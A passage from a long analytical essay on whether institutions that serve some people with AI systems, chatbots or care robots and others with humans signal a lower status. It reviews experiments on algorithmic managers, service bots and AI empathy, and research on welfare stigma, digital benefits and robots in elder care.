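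That study found a clearer difference in how complex people thought the job would look to others. They rated its complexity at 4.37 when it was managed by a person and 3.84 when it was managed by an algorithm (d = 0.43). Jago and colleagues think this explains the loss of status, because people assume that algorithms can only manage simple work and that anyone doing simple work has few valuable skills and is easy to replace. A statistical analysis was consistent with this account, but the researchers acknowledge that people might instead decide first that a job has low status and then assume it must be simple. They did not measure any other possible explanation in that study.

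People drew the same conclusion about others. Participants who imagined a colleague in the data job rated the colleague's status at 4.32 under a person and 3.84 under an algorithm. Those who imagined themselves in the job rated their own status at 3.81 and 3.57. The drop looks larger for the colleague, but the difference between the drops was not statistically significant. This supports the less obvious version of the third premise, in which Beth loses standing because of what others infer about her.

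The brainstorming study used a working AI manager. Participants named a coffee shop due to open in Los Angeles. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, commented on each person's first idea and scored a second attempt out of 50. The researchers offered a one-dollar bonus for the best fifth of the names. GPT-3 managed everyone, but the researchers told half the participants that their manager was a person, and they added a 20-second pause before each reply to make this believable.

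Before and after the task, participants rated how they were seen by the consulting company that supposedly employed their manager. Those who believed their manager was an algorithm gave lower ratings both times, and the gap hardly changed (0.42 points before and 0.46 after). They also thought the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect, rating it 4.95 compared with 5.49 in the other group (d = 0.43). Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so they still felt fairly well treated. Although they came to trust the algorithm about as much as the other group trusted their supposed human manager, they still felt less respected by the company.

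This is the best experimental evidence that Beth could get flawless service from the booth and still conclude that the clinic thinks less of her. It also suggests that she might not need to see Anne in the corridor to reach that conclusion, since these participants saw no better-treated colleague. Perhaps they compared the algorithm with the human boss they would normally expect.

But they were workers, and the explanation about simple work does not carry over easily to patients or pupils. A simple job may reflect badly on a worker's skills, but a simple illness does not reflect badly on the patient and is usually good news. Pupils are closer to the workers, because a child whose school gives her a machine for drilling fractions might conclude that the school expects little of her. Jago and colleagues also suspect that plainly difficult work, such as medicine or aerospace engineering, would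 keep its status if an algorithm managed it, because people would not need to judge its difficulty by its manager.

Another limitation is that the participants took part before ChatGPT came out, when it was easier to believe that machines could only handle simple tasks. Jago and colleagues say that experience with chatbots may have changed how people react. Only a repeat with people who use chatbots every day could show whether the effect still holds. The AI experiments that Raveendhran published in 2026 do not retest it, because they concern emotional support rather than status.

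### Saving money on the customer

Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* that people rated identical service lower when a bot provided it, because they thought the firm was cutting costs at their expense. The evidence comes from six experiments, according to the team's summary for managers, *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (2023).

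One of them took place in a Dutch coffee shop, where a humanoid robot called Pepper took some of the orders. *How to get people to like your chatbot*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports that Pepper's customers were 8.8 percent less satisfied and less likely to recommend the shop than customers who ordered from a person. In an online experiment, telling people that a bot had served them lowered their ratings by about 8.5 percent. These percentages are not on the same scale as d, so we can't tell whether the effect is larger or smaller than the one on workers' status.

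The researchers could also eliminate the dislike of bots. When customers served by the bot got a 20 percent discount, their ratings were within 0.4 percent of those from people who paid full price for a human. A bot that was clearly faster than a person and answered every question got higher ratings than the person. In the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), Castelo says the idea for the research came from changing a flight through Expedia, where a human agent had taken several minutes over each answer and the company's later bot replied almost instantly.

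These results support the first premise. Customers would not suspect a company of using bots to save money unless they knew that human attention costs more. Some see the price directly. Science Says notes that almost all American phone companies charge for a human agent when the automated helpline could have done the job.

The support for the second premise is weaker. A customer who thinks a company puts profit before service need not think it puts other customers before her, since it may be giving everyone poor service. The discount also casts doubt on the premise, because it seems to have satisfied people by making the bargain fair. However, the researchers measured satisfaction, not status, and someone can accept a discount and still feel slighted.

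Beth's cheaper plan is already a kind of discount. If she chose it to save money and sees the booth as part of the deal, she is in much the same position as the coffee-shop customers who paid less. But if it was the only plan she could afford, or a public programme put her on it, she would see the clinic saving money on her and not on Anne, while she got nothing in return. Her suspicion of cost-cutting could then become a belief about rank, because she would want to know why the clinic had chosen to economise on people like her.

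People seem to hold whoever installed a machine responsible for the service it gives. Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi (2025), in *Robots with Hearts*, summarise a 2020 study by Belanche and colleagues in which customers held a company more responsible for service by a robot than for service by an employee, whether the service succeeded or failed. This suggests that Beth will see the booth as something the clinic did rather than as bad luck, though it doesn't prove that the clinic is to blame for what she infers.

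Some of the dislike may have nothing to do with respect or money. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) attributes part of it to gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a first stage that may only lead to a second. Distrust of algorithms makes the reluctance worse. People were more willing to use a chatbot if they knew the average waiting time, and also if they were told more about what the chatbot could and could not do. If Beth resents the booth because she expects to describe her cough twice, the clinic can address her complaint by fixing the process.

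The same research found that people avoided chatbots more when the stakes were higher and when the experimenters made the difference between human and machine more realistic. Four of the five studies by Jago and colleagues asked people to imagine or predict a situation, with little at stake. Reactions in a real clinic might therefore be stronger.

### The same words from a machine

A frightened patient or a discouraged pupil may also want another person to care, whereas someone who orders coffee mainly wants coffee. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC Marshall, the business school at the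 researchers' university.

For an institution that is honest about using machines, the combined effect of the wording and the label is what matters. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes the results as showing that accurately labelled AI and human messages left people feeling equally heard, because the AI's better wording made up for the unwelcome label. By this measure, Beth would feel as heard with an openly artificial reply as with a human one.

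Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the label's effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People received AI-written responses to emotional situations in their own lives, and the researchers labelled each response as human or AI. People found the "human" responses more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The pattern held across short and long responses, different delays and several language models.

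The label mattered most for responses that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This makes sense if people think a machine can work out why they are upset but cannot care that they are. It also fits Pugh's idea of connective labour.

People also value medical advice less when they believe AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared three labels among 1,050 people: human, AI, and human with AI. They rated advice labelled as AI less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labelled as human, but just as easy to understand. They rated advice labelled as human with AI no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a "human" response less if they suspected AI had helped to write it.

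A clinic that adds a machine but keeps the doctor may therefore get less credit for keeping the doctor than it expects. If Anne's doctor tells her that an AI system drafted the advice, Anne might value it no more than Beth values hers. Patients who see little difference between a doctor who uses AI and AI alone will care less than the clinic does about whether AI assists the doctor or replaces the doctor.

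Not every study finds that the label matters. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a human or a chatbot. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner's response was, not on whether they thought the partner was human. The label may matter less for good news because someone who is celebrating has less need for a listener who shares their pain.

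Believing that machines do not care about anyone can also make people more comfortable, because they can then assume that a machine has no contempt for them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments with 3,341 American adults on support after minor slights, such as a rude remark. People worried less about what their supporter thought of them when it was an AI system, and felt better as a result.

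The review article *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that most people still prefer human empathy, even when they have rated the AI's words higher or have to wait for a person. Their willingness to wait is further evidence for the first premise, because it shows that they value human attention even where it is free.

### Feeling unheard and feeling outranked

None of this shows that people who feel less heard also feel lower in rank. If Anne's doctor typed throughout her appointment without looking up, Anne would feel unheard, but she would have no reason to think the clinic put Beth ahead of her.

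To feel outranked, Beth would also have to believe that the clinic gave other patients a listener because they matter more, and a questionnaire about how empathic a message was cannot measure that belief. Yin and colleagues suggest a connection when they say that people want to feel heard in order to know that they are valued. But someone can feel unvalued by a particular listener without concluding anything about their place in society.

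Some evidence suggests that people regard caring as a job for humans. Bhoumik and colleagues ran four experiments set in shops, restaurants and hotels, and found that customers thought less of a business that gave empathetic tasks to a robot and mechanical ones to its staff, and considered this division of work unethical. A shared expectation like this could be part of the convention that Hellman's account needs, because people cannot take the absence of human care as a slight unless they think a human should have provided it. Still, customers who disapprove of a hotel's robot receptionist may think that using it wrongs every guest equally.

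A direct test would give participants the same consultation with the same AI system, but vary what they knew about other patients. Some would learn that everybody used the system, some that the clinic sorted patients by symptoms, and some that it sorted them by insurance. The researchers would then ask both participants and onlookers how the clinic regarded the participants. If the second premise is right, status should fall most in the insurance group.

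None of the experiments described here did this, and none measured how much status patients, pupils or benefit claimants felt they had. Studies of workers give the premise reasonable support, but applying it to hospitals, schools and welfare offices is still an extrapolation.

### When platinum customers get the chatbot

Airlines and banks are closer to the situation in the argument, because they sort their customers openly. Some airlines and hotels list round-the-clock access to a dedicated human among the benefits of their higher tiers. Aruna Tatavarthy, Jareef Martuza and Helge Thorbjørnsen of the Norwegian business school NHH studied such customers in *Human Is Gold* (2025). The school's own article on the work, *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"* (Kragh, 2025), describes three main and three supplementary studies, with more than 4,000 American bank and airline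 customers.

Customers disliked chatbots even when the chatbots solved their problems, and those in the highest tiers disliked them most. The researchers connect this with a stronger sense of being unique and entitled to special treatment. Bhoumik and colleagues summarise a similar finding from an earlier study by Longoni and colleagues (2019), in which people who saw themselves as unique resisted medical AI more because they thought it would overlook what was individual about them.

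This supports the second premise, though the evidence comes from the highest-ranked customers. Tatavarthy calls talking to a human "the new status symbol", and platinum customers evidently see it that way, since the companies have told them what it means. One of the researchers also points out that advertising human help as a perk makes the basic service feel worse by comparison. That would affect customers who never had the perk, but we can't infer how they feel from a platinum customer's anger.

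The finding fits poorly with the third premise, that being ranked makes the people who get the machine worse off. Critics of machine service worry about people with little status, but here the people with the most status feel the loss most. One explanation is that they lose more relative to what they expected. A platinum customer expected a person and got a chatbot, whereas Beth may never have expected a doctor. Many platinum customers have also paid for their privileges, so part of their anger may be ordinary disappointment at not getting what they bought.

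People with low status might mind being served by a machine less because they lose less, or because experience has taught them not to expect much. Some may prefer the machine, as some low-income shoppers prefer robots that will not judge them. The case against the booth would be weaker if people like Beth lose less or prefer the machine, but if she is calm only because nobody has ever given her much attention, her calm does not excuse the clinic. Comparing how strongly different customers dislike chatbots cannot distinguish between these explanations.

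Giving human staff to whoever complains most about machines would therefore be a mistake. Tatavarthy advises companies to consider how many elite customers they might lose and to make sure those customers find human service worth the extra price. This is sensible advice for an airline, but a hospital that followed it would give doctors to patients like Anne and booths to patients like Beth, and could cite satisfaction scores to defend doing so.

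The researchers also found that describing the chatbot as "personalized", "premium" or "highly rated" reduced the dislike by up to a third. So a machine does not have to signal low rank, and a company can even make one a privilege. But "premium" only means something if other customers get an ordinary version. A public clinic could truthfully tell all its patients that its booth is highly rated or takes account of their medical history, but not that each of them has the superior booth.

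### Who chose the machine

*The AI Gap* found that people with higher status use chatbots more. We would expect them to avoid chatbots if using a machine always signalled low status. The survey's 1,000 respondents reported their own class on a ten-step ladder of social position. *The AI Gap* calls the association between class and chatbot use strong, but its figures give a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.18, which is modest. Chance is very unlikely to explain the association.

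People on the lower steps also used chatbots more for entertainment and general conversation, and were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", while people higher up used them more for work and study. The respondents were all native English speakers on a website that pays people to take part in research, so the poorest and least connected people were probably missing. The survey measured how often people used chatbots, but not whether an institution had ever given them one in place of a person.

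A lawyer who tells a chatbot to shorten a contract has chosen the tool, gives it orders and can ignore what it produces. Beth did not choose the booth, and she has to answer its questions to get her X-ray. In the experiments by Jago and colleagues, the algorithms that lowered people's status were more like the booth, because they gave instructions and judged the results. High-status people may be happy to have machines working under them but still object to having one placed over them or between them and a doctor.

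Choice and control usually go together, so the survey cannot show which of them matters. Someone who chooses a machine may also still see a loss of status in it. In the data-management study, 51 percent of participants asked to see job advertisements with algorithmic managers instead of human ones, although on average they expected such jobs to carry less status. Jago and colleagues suggest that some were just curious.

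*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that earlier experiments on empathy mostly assigned people to a human or an AI system, whereas outside the laboratory people often choose where to look for sympathy. If choice affects what people infer from being served by a machine, the clinic could change what the booth signals to Beth by letting her choose between it and a doctor. The doctor would have to be a real alternative, though. If the choice were between the booth today and an appointment in six weeks, Beth might infer much the same thing as if she had no choice.

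## Stigma in public services meant for the poor

Governments ran separate services for poor people long before machines could staff them, and researchers have studied the effects for decades. This research is the best available test of the third premise, that being ranked makes people who get the lesser service worse off. It covers patients and benefit claimants, who were not in the experiments on machines and status.

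### The case against separate services

The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss made the classic case against services meant only for the poor in *The Role of Redistribution in Social Policy*, which he presented to American social security officials in December 1964. Britain's poor law, which survived in some form until 1948, helped only people whom officials judged to be both poor and deserving. Titmuss accepted that some help reached those in the greatest need, but he objected that officials had to pass moral judgement on applicants to choose between them, so the system "could only be redistributive by being discriminatory and socially divisive". He thought this damaged the self-respect of the people it helped. The officials' attitudes outlasted the law, and nearly two decades of recruitment and retraining had only partly removed them.

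Titmuss's remedy was to put everyone in the same service. The National Health Service, which opened to the whole population in 1948, replaced what he called "second-class services for second-class citizens" with one standard of care. Free school lunches show why this could work. If only poor pupils eat free, anyone watching the till can see who is poor, which is no longer possible when every pupil eats free. Titmuss also noticed that middle-class patients joined the health service and mostly stayed, and that their more articulate demands helped to raise standards for everybody.

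He did not think a shared service was enough to make people equal. After 15 years, richer patients were still seeing more specialists, using more of the beds in the better hospitals and getting more psychotherapy, because they knew how to use the system. *Issues and theories of social policy in Britain* (2022) quotes him as writing in 1968 that universalism "was not by itself alone, enough". If the clinic sent both Anne and Beth to the booth, it would no longer rank them openly, but Anne might still know what to say to get through to a doctor.

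One of Titmuss's examples goes against the worry that being served by a machine signals low status. Officials could stop a lone mother's benefit if they believed that a man was living with her, and they had to rely on hearsay and moral judgement to decide. A rich man with several former wives could deduct their maintenance from his taxable income, and Titmuss described that decision as "automatic and impersonal". Both were getting public help with the costs of a family, but only the mother had to satisfy an official about her private life. Impersonal treatment was a privilege of the rich in this case, and a machine that paid poor people what they were owed without inspecting them would extend it to them.

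### Stigma as a cost of claiming

Titmuss relied on history and did not measure how claimants felt. Economists came to stigma through a puzzle about behaviour, which is that many people do not claim money they are entitled to. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, report that as many as half of the Americans who qualify for government benefits do not receive them. In 1983 the economist Robert Moffitt proposed that stigma is a cost of being on welfare, which people weigh against the money. In a simple version of the model, a person claims only if

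benefit > hassle + stigma.

Hassle is the time and trouble of claiming a benefit. Stigma is the amount of money that would exactly compensate someone for the shame of claiming and any loss of other people's respect.

A machine may reduce stigma by sparing claimants the shame of facing an official, but it may also add to it by making them feel that the agency has sent them to the lesser service. Suppose Carl and Dina both qualify for a benefit of $50 a week. Carl hates explaining himself to officials. Dina doesn't much mind officials, but she would take it badly if the agency gave her a machine while other people saw an adviser. The table shows invented weekly costs for each of them.

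| | Hassle | Shame of facing an official | Sense of getting the lesser service | Total cost | Claims $50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, with an official | $15 | $35 | $5 | $55 | No |
| Carl, with a machine | $15 | $5 | $20 | $40 | Yes |
| Dina, with an official | $15 | $10 | $5 | $30 | Yes |
| Dina, with a machine | $15 | $5 | $35 | $55 | No |

The machine removes $30 worth of shame for Carl and adds $15 worth of feeling second-class, so he starts to claim. For Dina, it removes only $5 worth of shame and adds $30 worth of feeling second-class, so she stops. In general, a machine makes claiming more attractive if the shame it removes outweighs the extra hassle and the feeling of being second-class that it adds. The model doesn't show whether most claimants are like Carl or like Dina.

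It does show that an agency could wrongly conclude from its application figures that the machine does claimants no harm. Suppose the machine also saves Dina a bus journey and cuts her hassle from $15 to $5. Her total cost is now $45, so she still claims, and the agency sees no fall in applications. But she gains only $5 a week from claiming, down from $20 with an official. Someone desperate for the $50 would also be harmed, because they would claim in every row of the table and bear all the stigma.

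Some economists have suggested that stigma is useful because it keeps away people who do not really need help, a possibility mentioned in *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2025). If so, this screening might count as a strong reason for ranking people, which the fourth premise allows. But Carl and Dina, who differ in what they find humiliating, could be equally poor. A system that relies on humiliation will turn away proud people who need help as well as comfortable people who do not.

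### How much stigma matters

Many researchers after Moffitt measured how many eligible people failed to claim a benefit and attributed whatever they could not otherwise explain to stigma. This method can easily overstate stigma, since people may not know about the benefit or may give up on the form.

Celhay and colleagues avoided the problem by studying people who had already claimed benefits. They matched two national surveys with payment records from New York State for 2007 to 2012, and looked for households that received benefits but did not report them. In the larger survey, 25 percent of households on food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) and 59 percent of those on cash welfare did not report the benefit. Few households reported benefits they had not received.

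Many of these people had probably forgotten or misremembered. To isolate stigma, the researchers assumed that people feel less ashamed of something their neighbours also do, and checked whether recipients were more open about a benefit in areas where more households received it. When the share of households on food stamps was 10 percentage points higher, recipients were 0.9 percentage points less likely to fail to report them. For cash welfare, the figure was 3.2 points.

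The pattern for food stamps appeared among people interviewed in person or by telephone, but not among those who answered by post. Interviewers contacted only households that had not returned the form, so the two groups already differed. However, the researchers adjusted for many of the differences, and forgetfulness alone would not explain why neighbours mattered only in interviews.

The effect is small. Between a neighbourhood where 30 percent of households get food stamps and one where 10 percent do, fewer than 2 in every 100 recipients would answer differently. Still, the findings suggest that Carl's reaction is real, because this sign of shame disappeared when people did not have to admit anything to a person. They also suggest that a machine used only by a small, poor minority would carry more stigma than one used by most of the neighbourhood.

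Lasky-Fink and colleagues measured stigma directly, in four surveys of 11,164 Americans. In one, people answered questions about either a programme for the poor or Social Security, the universal pension scheme. They attached 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations more stigma to the programmes for the poor (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). These gaps are similar to or larger than the loss of status that workers reported under algorithmic managers, although the two sets of studies measured different things.

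Programmes for the poor differ from Social Security in many other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 4,000 people. Each person read descriptions of two invented programmes and chose the more stigmatised one. People were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to choose a programme limited to families of three with incomes of $10,000 or less than one with a limit of $58,000. This supports Titmuss, since people saw more stigma in programmes that admitted only the very poor, even when other features varied at random.

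The effect of a programme's requirements on shame depended on people's politics. Conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme with heavy paperwork and other requirements than of one with light requirements, perhaps because they felt the requirements proved that recipients had earned the help. Liberals were 3.2 points more likely to say they would be ashamed of the programme with heavy requirements. A machine that makes claiming effortless could therefore reduce shame among liberals and increase it among conservatives.

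Among people on low incomes, those whose expected shame was one standard deviation higher were also 18.8 percentage points less likely to say they would apply. This difference is large, but it is based on answers about a hypothetical application. It may also partly reflect a general dislike of welfare, which would make people both expect to feel ashamed and say they would not apply.

The same survey partly supports the other version of the third premise, in which people lose out because of what others think of them. People who thought worse of recipients were more willing to accept burdensome rules for them, such as work requirements and demands for documents. If a separate service lowers the public's opinion of its users, voters may tolerate making the service worse. The survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated, not that one causes the other.

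The best evidence on real applications comes from rent assistance in Denver and Austin. Lasky-Fink and Linos, in *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, found that telling renters about the aid raised requests for an application by 52 percent compared with sending nothing. Messages reworded to make the aid seem less shameful raised requests by about 18 percent compared with plain information. The first experiment alone covered about 25,000 presumed renters, according to the researchers' article for The Conversation. Completed applications rose less, by about 11 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of an earlier version of the paper.

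So reducing stigma helped, but ignorance was the bigger obstacle. *Stigma in the System*, a 2025 summary of University of Bristol research commissioned by the anti-poverty charity Turn2us, reports something similar among British claimants. Of 410 claimants who had waited at least two months before applying, 61 percent had not known or had been unsure what they were eligible for. Only 16 percent said they had been embarrassed about what people would think. Some said they did not see themselves as someone who would claim benefits, which may also reflect stigma, and 29 percent gave at least one of these two reasons. But all 410 eventually claimed, so these figures leave out anyone who was too ashamed to claim at all.

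Earlier attempts to isolate the effect of stigma had mixed results, and Lasky-Fink and colleagues think one reason is that programmes differ so much. Cash welfare and rental assistance were the most stigmatised in their survey. People expected less contempt for receiving the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers through the tax system. Its recipients have jobs, which probably explains part of the difference. They also get their money much as Titmuss's rich taxpayer does, by filling in a form that people of all incomes use.

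### How staff treat people

*The Role of Stigma in Access to Health Care for the Poor* (Allen, Wright and colleagues, 2014) draws on a survey and follow-up interviews with 574 low-income American adults. Many who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, said that health services had treated them badly or that they feared this would happen. The stigma came most often from encounters with doctors or other providers that felt demeaning, and less often from shame about public insurance or charity care.

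Those who had experienced stigma also had more unmet health needs, thought less of their care and reported worse health. The third premise predicts this, but the cause could run the other way. Sick people see more doctors, so they are more likely to meet a rude one, and someone whose treatment has failed may remember the doctor less favorably.

These findings seem to conflict with the more recent survey, in which shame predicted unwillingness to apply better than the expectation of bad treatment did. But the two studies may describe different stages. Shame could keep people from applying, while contempt hurts those already receiving care. If so, replacing a rude receptionist with a machine would help existing patients more than it would help people who don't apply because they would be ashamed to be on Medicaid.

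A clinic can also make patients feel stigmatised when nobody there is rude. In *I probably have access, but I can't afford it*, a study of access to contraception in the US state of Georgia, Blossom, a 33-year-old woman, describes the guards at clinics for poor patients. "Why do you need security at low-income places vs. high-income places?" she asks, and wonders whether the clinics think their patients are criminals. Another woman said that going to a large community health centre reminded her that she was poor and had made a bad decision in life. Both women inferred their status from how the clinics were set up, as the second premise predicts, although no machine was involved.

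British benefit claimants describe contempt from staff and suspicion built into the rules. In the Turn2us survey, 64 percent of current claimants said the system felt as if it was trying to catch them out, and 49 percent said it made them feel undeserving. Forty-two percent agreed that the staff who assessed them had lacked empathy. One woman who had worked in recruitment for seven years recalled a Jobcentre adviser asking whether she had made a CV. In an account Amnesty International published in 2025, a claimant said that when she had a panic attack in a Jobcentre, a member of staff told her to go upstairs to her appointment or lose money.

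Human service like this does nothing to show a person's worth, and Beth might reasonably prefer the booth. Some people choose machines because they expect humans to be biased. But another claimant in the Turn2us research complained about staff who asked everybody the same questions and ticked boxes, saying, "You just feel like you don't matter." A machine that asked the same questions would not obviously be better.

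### Claiming without a caseworker

Many people already apply for benefits online without dealing with an official. In *Digitalisation of social protection* (2025), Dubois and Peroni of the European Union agency Eurofound conclude that this can reduce the stigma of applying at a local benefits office, though they don't quantify the reduction. They also warn that online claiming can shut some people out and risks dehumanising the system. At least five EU countries and Norway have benefits that people can claim only online, while just 55.6 percent of people in the EU have basic digital skills.

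According to their report, benefits for people in vulnerable situations, such as housing support and minimum-income payments, tend to be less digital than other benefits, partly because they need more complicated checks. This complicates the idea that machines are for the poor. Estonia pays child benefit automatically, without parents having to ask, for 99.99 percent of registered births. People with unusual jobs or family circumstances often cannot use automatic systems and have to make their case to an official. As in Titmuss's example, these countries question people in difficulty but not ordinary families.

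Other automated systems still question claimants but have removed the person who might have helped them answer. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks described early American examples in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana replaced local caseworkers with online forms and call centres, and claimants who made a paperwork mistake could lose benefits for "failure to cooperate". Eubanks called such systems a digital poorhouse, after the institutions where the poor once had to live to get help.

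Amnesty International's *Too much technology, not enough empathy*, a 2025 report on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, draws on interviews with 783 people between October 2024 and January 2025. One claimant, who described herself as quite illiterate, could not open the letters the department sent to her phone. "I haven't got an iPad. I can't afford an iPad," she said. Imogen Richmond-Bishop, an Amnesty researcher, told the organisation's press office that the technology demeans people's needs, especially when they cannot get the help they need from a human caseworker.

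In the model's terms, most of this testimony is about hassle. The woman without an iPad cannot use the service, and she would have the same complaint if the department had put rich and poor alike online. Other complaints in the report concern surveillance and the collection of private data, which can be more serious than a loss of standing but are different harms. Amnesty's word "dehumanising" covers all these harms. Amnesty was also campaigning to change the system, and its published accounts do not compare online claimants with similar people who saw a caseworker. The accounts show that digital welfare can make poor people miserable, but not how much of that misery comes from feeling ranked below people who get a human.

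A fairer comparison would give two groups the same benefit under the same rules, with one group dealing with a good caseworker and the other with a good machine. Without it, we cannot say whether real claimants are more like Carl or Dina, though both kinds probably exist.

### What a machine-only tier would reproduce

Research on older services suggests that they produce stigma when they serve poor people separately, mark them visibly, require them to prove need, or employ staff who treat them with contempt. An AI service could keep some of these features and remove others, depending on how an institution sets it up.

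If only patients on Beth's plan use the booth, they will be separated from other patients however clever the machine is. Such separation worried Titmuss most, and the experiment on income limits suggests that onlookers would attach more stigma to the booth the poorer its users had to be.

Visibility is easier to change. A booth in the corridor shows everyone in the waiting room who is on the cheaper plan, just as a separate lunch queue shows who is poor. If Beth used the same system on her phone, her neighbours would not see her using it. She might still feel ashamed of being on the cheaper plan, but people who didn't know she used the service could not look down on her for it.

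Automation could either reduce or increase how much people have to prove about their need. If the agency already holds someone's income records, software can pay them without asking anything, and they never have to make what Wolff called a shameful revelation. But a chatbot can also ask fifty questions and require a photograph of every document, while an official with a queue has a reason to stop after ten. Denmark lets people with disabilities or language barriers opt out of its compulsory online services. This is humane, but exemptions like it can mean that people also have to prove they need to deal with a person.

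A machine's clearest advantage is that it need not show contempt by sighing, staring or talking down to people. For patients like those whom Allen and colleagues interviewed, that would remove the most common source of stigma. However, claimants who feel that the system is trying to catch them out are also reacting to its rules. If an agency writes the same suspicion into a chatbot's questions, claimants will still face it, and the chatbot cannot decide to treat them kindly.

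The machine would also lack the protection that middle-class patients gave the early health service. When a shared service fails, middle-class users complain, and institutions tend to listen to them. If only poor people use the machine, its faults can last much longer, and it may become the second-class service they suspected it was.

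## Robots and automated care for older people

Ruth is 82 and lives alone. A small robot on her kitchen table reminds her to take her pills and asks how she slept. A neighbour who notices it may think Ruth is getting frail or must be lonely. If the neighbour also knows that a care worker who visited every morning has stopped coming, she may think the council no longer considers Ruth worth a worker's time. Researchers often discuss both reactions in terms of stigma and dignity, but only the second is relevant to whether people read machine service as a ranking of who deserves attention.

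A need signal marks someone as frail, ill or lonely, and a replacement signal marks them as not worth a carer's time. Each can occur without the other. If a rich man buys a robot and keeps his private nurse, visitors may conclude that his health is failing, but not that anyone has given up on him. If a hospital replaces night nurses with robots on the wards for its poorest patients, people learn nothing new about the patients' health, since they already know the patients are ill, but they may conclude that these patients matter less. A need signal can also come without a machine, from a walking frame or a nurse's car outside the house every morning.

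### Shame at needing help

*A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 90 people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Participants included 32 older adults who needed care, and relatives, friends and professionals who looked after them. Most of the older adults had a robot at home, for six weeks in Italy and two weeks elsewhere. The main robot, Misty, stood on a table and had eyes on a screen. It read out reminders that caregivers had entered but could not understand speech.

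When the researchers came to install the robots, some of the older adults said they were ashamed to have one at home because it could be a sign that they needed care. They had not yet lived with the robots, and some participants later said they would miss theirs. The researchers do not say how many felt ashamed, and the only remark they quote on the subject comes from a Dutch caregiver. Dutch households also tried a character on a tablet, which this caregiver thought would cause less embarrassment because it was less noticeable.

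This shame is a response to the signal that a person needs help. The older adults took part with a professional caregiver and a relative or friend, so the robot's presence did not mean that nobody came to see them. Most of them thought the robot would be more useful to somebody frailer. They may have been right, but people who wanted to avoid looking frail would say the same.

Dosso, Kailley and colleagues (2023), in *Older adult perspectives on emotion and stigma in social robots*, asked people how they would feel about being seen with a robot. They ran seven online workshops from Vancouver with 27 older adults, two of whom had dementia, and 17 care partners of people with dementia. Participants watched videos of a pet-like robot and a tabletop robot, then discussed whether they would show a robot to people at home or take it to a coffee shop. Some looked forward to showing it off, but others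 expected ridicule or suspicion. One imagined people talking about "that eccentric lady bringing her little robot", and another feared that people would question their competence.

Dosso and colleagues quote worries about stigma only from care partners. One of the two men with dementia expected the robot to improve his standing, because it would show others that he could "deal with something in my life by using a device". The discussion was also hypothetical, and ten of the 25 older adults without dementia were only in their fifties.

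Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, interviewed 26 only children who lived in Europe and had at least one parent in another part of the world, usually China. The researchers asked them about using sensors, cameras or a robot to help care for their parents from a distance. One woman imagined her parents being the only people in their building who went for walks with a robot, and wondered whether the neighbours would accept it. Another participant said that such robots suited people who were very lonely or had social anxiety. Both were predicting how others would see their parents, and the researchers did not interview the parents.

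Older people's preferences also suggest that it matters whether a robot signals that its user needs help. Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, summarise research suggesting that older people may avoid robots because they associate them with frailty and dependence. In one of the studies they review, 20 older adults preferred to think of robots as tools or pets, which the researchers connected with keeping their dignity and independence. A robot seen as a pet also seems less likely to signal that a machine has replaced a human carer, because people don't expect pets to do a carer's job.

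Designers can weaken a need signal by making the robot smaller. The signal may also weaken as robots become common, just as people in New York were more open about food stamps where more of their neighbours received them. Neither change would do much to weaken a replacement signal. If every flat on Ruth's street had a discreet robot because the council had stopped sending care workers there, the residents could still conclude that the council cared less about their street than about others.

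### A robot in the carer's place

In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) studied reactions to a robot arm that would help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. They held focus groups with 16 nurses from hospitals and a nursing home in Germany, and interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives. Participants thought patients might feel less worthy if a robot touched them instead of a person. One nurse said people mainly knew robot arms from car production lines, so a patient might feel like "the subject of mass processing". A patient disliked the idea of "such a soulless being" carrying out the movements.

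Nielsen and colleagues were looking for ethical risks, so their questions invited answers like these. They asked nurses how the robot could affect the esteem of patients and caregivers, and asked patients and relatives what negative consequences it could have. Participants knew the robot only from a presentation or a short video. The robot would also have worked alongside a nurse, although one relative feared that the nurse would communicate with the robot more than with the patient.

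A factory treats every car alike, and a patient could object to being handled that way even if the hospital handled everyone the same, so the production-line comparison is not quite about rank either. Replacing staff with the robot arm would signal lowered status more clearly if the hospital reserved human handling for its private patients.

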